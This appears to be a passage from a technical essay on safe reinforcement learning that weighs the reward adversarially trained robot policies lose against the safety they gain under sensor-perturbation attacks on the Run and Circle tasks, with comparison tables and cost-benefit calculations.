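*TCRL* acknowledges that its policy sacrifices some reward when unattacked. The policy lost less reward than ADV-PPOL(MC) on three of the four tasks but had a higher cost under the MC attack on all four, so the two methods' losses correspond to different levels of protection. The reward losses for the ball on Circle are probably overstated, because the undefended ball earned some of its reward by breaking the constraint. Its unattacked cost was 7.8, above the budget of 5.

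### Why the Circle tasks cost more

On Run, a car that drives 3% slower loses about 3% of its reward. On Circle, keeping away from the boundary can be much more expensive. Apart from a term specific to each robot, the reward at each step is

(x v_y − y v_x) / (1 + |√(x² + y²) − R|),

where (x, y) is the robot's position, (v_x, v_y) is its velocity and R is the radius of the circle. The numerator is larger when the robot moves quickly around the centre at a greater distance from it. The denominator is 1 plus the robot's distance from the circle. Moving inward, away from the boundary, lowers the numerator and raises the denominator.

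Suppose the circle has a radius of 7 and the safe zone ends at x = 6. At the point where y = 0, a car driving along the boundary at speed v earns 6v/(1 + 1) = 3v. If it drives half a unit further inside, at x = 5.5, it earns 5.5v/(1 + 1.5) = 2.2v, which is 27% less reward at the same speed. To lose the same share on Run, the car would have to slow from 1.49 to about 1.09. The average loss over a lap would be smaller, because the car can follow the circle closely where the circle lies inside the zone.

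The car probably also needs a larger margin on Circle than the error in its position reading alone would require. The attacker can falsify the heading and speed as well, and a car that turns back slightly too late keeps moving outward until it finishes the turn. Driving more slowly would reduce this overshoot, but also the reward. Liu and colleagues don't report speeds or distances from the boundary, so it is unclear how much of the lost reward came from the larger margin and how much from slower driving.

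An attack can restore some of this reward, as it does on Run. The MAD attack raised the reward of the MR-trained car on Circle from 275 to 318, while its average cost was only 0.1. The car must normally be driving well inside the safety limit. This doesn't prove that the margin was wasted, because the car might need it against a more harmful attack.

### Telling a margin from a failure to learn

A policy can also lose reward because it never learned the task, like the smoothed drone on Run and the smoothed ants on Circle that hardly moved. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* leaves out a released drone checkpoint with the MR penalty because it earned almost no reward. It also reports that smoothing reduced a drone's unattacked reward on Run from 1,137 to 553, though that drone still flew.

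One way to tell the two apart is to see how a policy responds to an attack that pushes it towards reward. The adversarially trained car on Run increased its reward from 506 to 553 under MC without a violation, so it had a safety margin it could use. The inactive drone's reward went from 0.3 to 0.4, and its zero cost is not evidence of how a drone that performs the task would handle false readings.

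An evaluator should also look at each training run separately. The MR-trained drone on Run had an average unattacked reward of 226 with a standard deviation of 74. Four runs at 263 and one at 78 would give these figures. In that case, four of the drones would have done as well as the average MC-trained drone, and the low average would mostly reflect one failed run rather than reward lost to a wider margin.

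A strong attacker early in training can cause this kind of failure by suppressing exploration, so ε starts small and grows. The same problem arises without an attacker. *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) argues that enforcing the full constraint from the start makes early exploration inefficient. Its algorithm, ESB-CPO, loosens the constraint on unsafe transitions at first and tightens it later. In tests that included Bullet-Safety-Gym, it gradually met the cost limit and earned more reward than the baselines under the same limit. A growing ε has a similar effect, but the budget stays fixed while stronger attacks make it harder to meet. If exploration is part of the difficulty, a better schedule might recover some of the lost reward without reducing the final margin.

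### Whether plain caution would do as well

If adversarial training works mainly by making the car slower, a designer could slow the car directly and save the computation. The cars trained with FOCOPS in the 2026 study of demonstration attacks appear to support this. On Run they earned rewards of 721 to 794, compared with 853 for the undefended PPO-Lagrangian car, so they drove roughly 7% to 15% more slowly. They had zero cost at radii up to 0.10, both under the demonstration attack and under a version using the policy's own gradients. At 0.20, their cost was 29 to 68, compared with 257 for the PPO-Lagrangian car.

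The speed example predicts roughly this pattern. Cars that are 7% and 15% slower than 1.49 drive at about 1.39 and 1.26. An attack that lowers the speed reading by 0.10 would make them speed up to 1.49 and 1.36, both under the limit of 1.50. Lowering the reading by 0.20 would make them speed up to 1.59 and 1.46, so only the faster car would exceed the limit.

Two details weaken this as evidence for plain caution. Fan and colleagues say only that the cars were trained with FOCOPS, so some may also have had adversarial training. Liu and colleagues' FOCOPS cars earned rewards of 473 to 509 on Run, with the adversarially trained ones at the lower end. Scaled to the newer study's longer episodes, that is about 720 to 775, close to the reported range. The attacks may also have been too weak to reveal the danger. Liu and colleagues' undefended FOCOPS car had a cost of 27 under MC at a radius of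 only 0.05.

Liu and colleagues' results allow a better comparison because they include several undefended algorithms whose cars earn different rewards. The table gives each car's unattacked reward, then the higher of its average costs under MC and MR. The number after SAC-Lagrangian is the size of its bonus for random actions.

| Policy | Run: reward | Run: cost | Circle: reward | Circle: cost |
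|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 561 | 184.1 | 447 | 89.2 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, 0.1 | 545 | 167.8 | 414 | 112.5 |
| CVPO | 530 | 23.2 | 412 | 98.0 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, 0.01 | 521 | 73.3 | 437 | 92.5 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, 0.001 | 516 | 90.5 | 437 | 65.9 |
| FOCOPS | 509 | 27.0 | 304 | 48.9 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, 0.0001 | 435 | 41.9 | 370 | 84.2 |
| ADV-PPOL(MC) | 506 | 0.0 | 270 | 9.0 |
| ADV-PPOL(MR) | 498 | 0.0 | 275 | 2.2 |
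| FOCOPS trained against MC | 473 | 0.6 | 269 | 1.0 |
| FOCOPS trained against MR | 487 | 0.6 | 306 | 1.6 |

On Run, the undefended FOCOPS car earned a reward of 509, and the car trained with ADV-PPOL(MC) earned 506. The FOCOPS car's cost was 85% below that of the undefended PPO-Lagrangian car but still more than five times the budget, while the ADV-PPOL(MC) car had almost no violations.

The Circle comparison is cleaner because both cars use the same base algorithm, FOCOPS. The car trained against MR had a slightly higher unattacked reward than the undefended car and a cost of 1.6 instead of 48.9, so its protection did not come from a lower unattacked reward.

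A low reward does not by itself make a car safe. Among the undefended cars on Run, SAC-Lagrangian with a bonus of 0.001 earned about as much reward as FOCOPS but had more than three times the safety cost. With the smallest bonus, it earned less than any defended car and still had a cost of 42, though its rewards varied so much that the car may have driven fast in some runs and hardly at all in others.

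But these cars were not trained to be cautious, so they don't show what deliberate caution could achieve. A fair test would be to train undefended policies with progressively tighter budgets, choose the one whose unattacked reward matches that of the defended policy, and run the same attacks on both. Adversarial training would be worth its extra computation only if the defended policy had the lower safety cost under attack. None of the studies compared here ran this test.

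A tighter budget may not produce the margin such a test needs. The undefended car on Run already had a cost of 0.16, so lowering its budget from 5 to 1 would probably change nothing. It could keep driving at 1.49 even with a budget close to zero. In a related experiment without attacks, *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) retrained PPOSauté, another constrained algorithm, with a budget of 5 instead of 25. On the HalfCheetah velocity task, the average cost fell from 17.1 to 3.7, but the reward fell by only 2%. Since the robot could avoid most violations while losing so little reward, it probably did not move far from its speed limit.

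Tighter budgets are also hard to enforce on some tasks:

- In *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark in which the policy receives camera images, PPO-Lagrangian kept to each of several budgets, and tighter ones gave lower rewards. A matched comparison would be feasible there.
- In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, PPOSauté met the budget of 5 on five of six velocity tasks but on none of 16 navigation tasks.
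- *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark of piano-playing robot hands, tried four cost limits from 4.32 to 144 with two constrained algorithms. Both ended training above the strictest limit. Stricter limits lowered the reward of one algorithm, but relaxing them did not consistently help the other.
- In extra experiments for *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), PPO-Lagrangian failed to converge on any of six small tasks with a cost limit of 0.5. The suggested cause on two of them is that the multiplier adapted too slowly.

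For the Run task, it would be better to tighten the speed limit used in training. Suppose an undefended car trains with a lower limit until its unattacked reward matches the 506 of ADV-PPOL(MC). If reward is proportional to speed, the car drives at about 1.34. If the attack then raises its speed by 11%, as it did for the faster undefended car, it reaches 1.497, just under the true limit of 1.50. If the attack instead adds about 0.17, the same amount it added to the faster car, it reaches 1.51 and violates the constraint on nearly every step. The outcome is too close to predict, so only the experiment could show whether adversarial training beats a lower speed limit here.

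The equivalent on Circle would be to train with a narrower safe zone. The FOCOPS results suggest that adversarial training would have a clearer advantage there, because the policy has to turn the car in the right place as well as control its speed.

### When the price is worth paying

Let p be the share of episodes in which someone attacks. Let L be what the defence loses in an unattacked episode and G what it gains in an attacked one, with violations converted into units of reward. On average, the defence pays off if

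p > L/(L + G).

Suppose the car trained against MR faces the MR attack, and the operator considers one violation as bad as losing 1% of the undefended car's unattacked reward for an episode. On Run, the defence reduces reward by about 62 in an unattacked episode. In an attacked episode, it prevents 184 violations, equivalent to 1,032 of reward, and reduces reward by 73, for a net gain of 959. The defence is therefore worthwhile if more than 62/(62 + 959), or about 6%, of episodes are attacked. On Circle, the loss is 166 and the net gain is 376, so the threshold is 31%. If a violation is as bad as losing 10% of the reward, the thresholds fall to about 0.5% and 3%.

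This calculation assumes that enough reward can compensate for a violation, a tradeoff that constrained policies are meant to avoid. If the budget must hold under attack, the designer should choose the policy with the highest reward among those that meet it under attack, regardless of how often attacks occur.

The choice of defence also depends on the type of sensor error. If the car's sensors are noisy but correct on average, training on random noise loses much less reward than adversarial training. It kept 99% of the unattacked reward on Run and 96% on Circle, and it brought the cost under random noise within the budget on both tasks. A faulty sensor that always reads too low calls for the wider margin, even though the fault is not an attack.

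The reward lost to adversarial training can disappear or become a gain when disturbances are common. On Circle, the MC-trained drone earned more than twice as much reward under MC as the undefended drone. Under an attack designed to reduce reward, the MC-trained ant earned 548 on Run and the undefended ant earned 498. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar reversal when it disturbed the physics of a simulated running robot instead of its readings. The robustly trained policy earned less than the others in training, but in a disturbed test environment it earned the most and stayed within its safety threshold.

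The amount of lost reward also depends on the radius ε, which the designer chooses. In the speed example, the policy must stay ε below the limit, so setting ε to twice the sensors' real errors doubles the margin for no benefit. Liu and colleagues trained at a single radius for each robot and task, so their results don't show how quickly reward falls as ε grows on the harder tasks.
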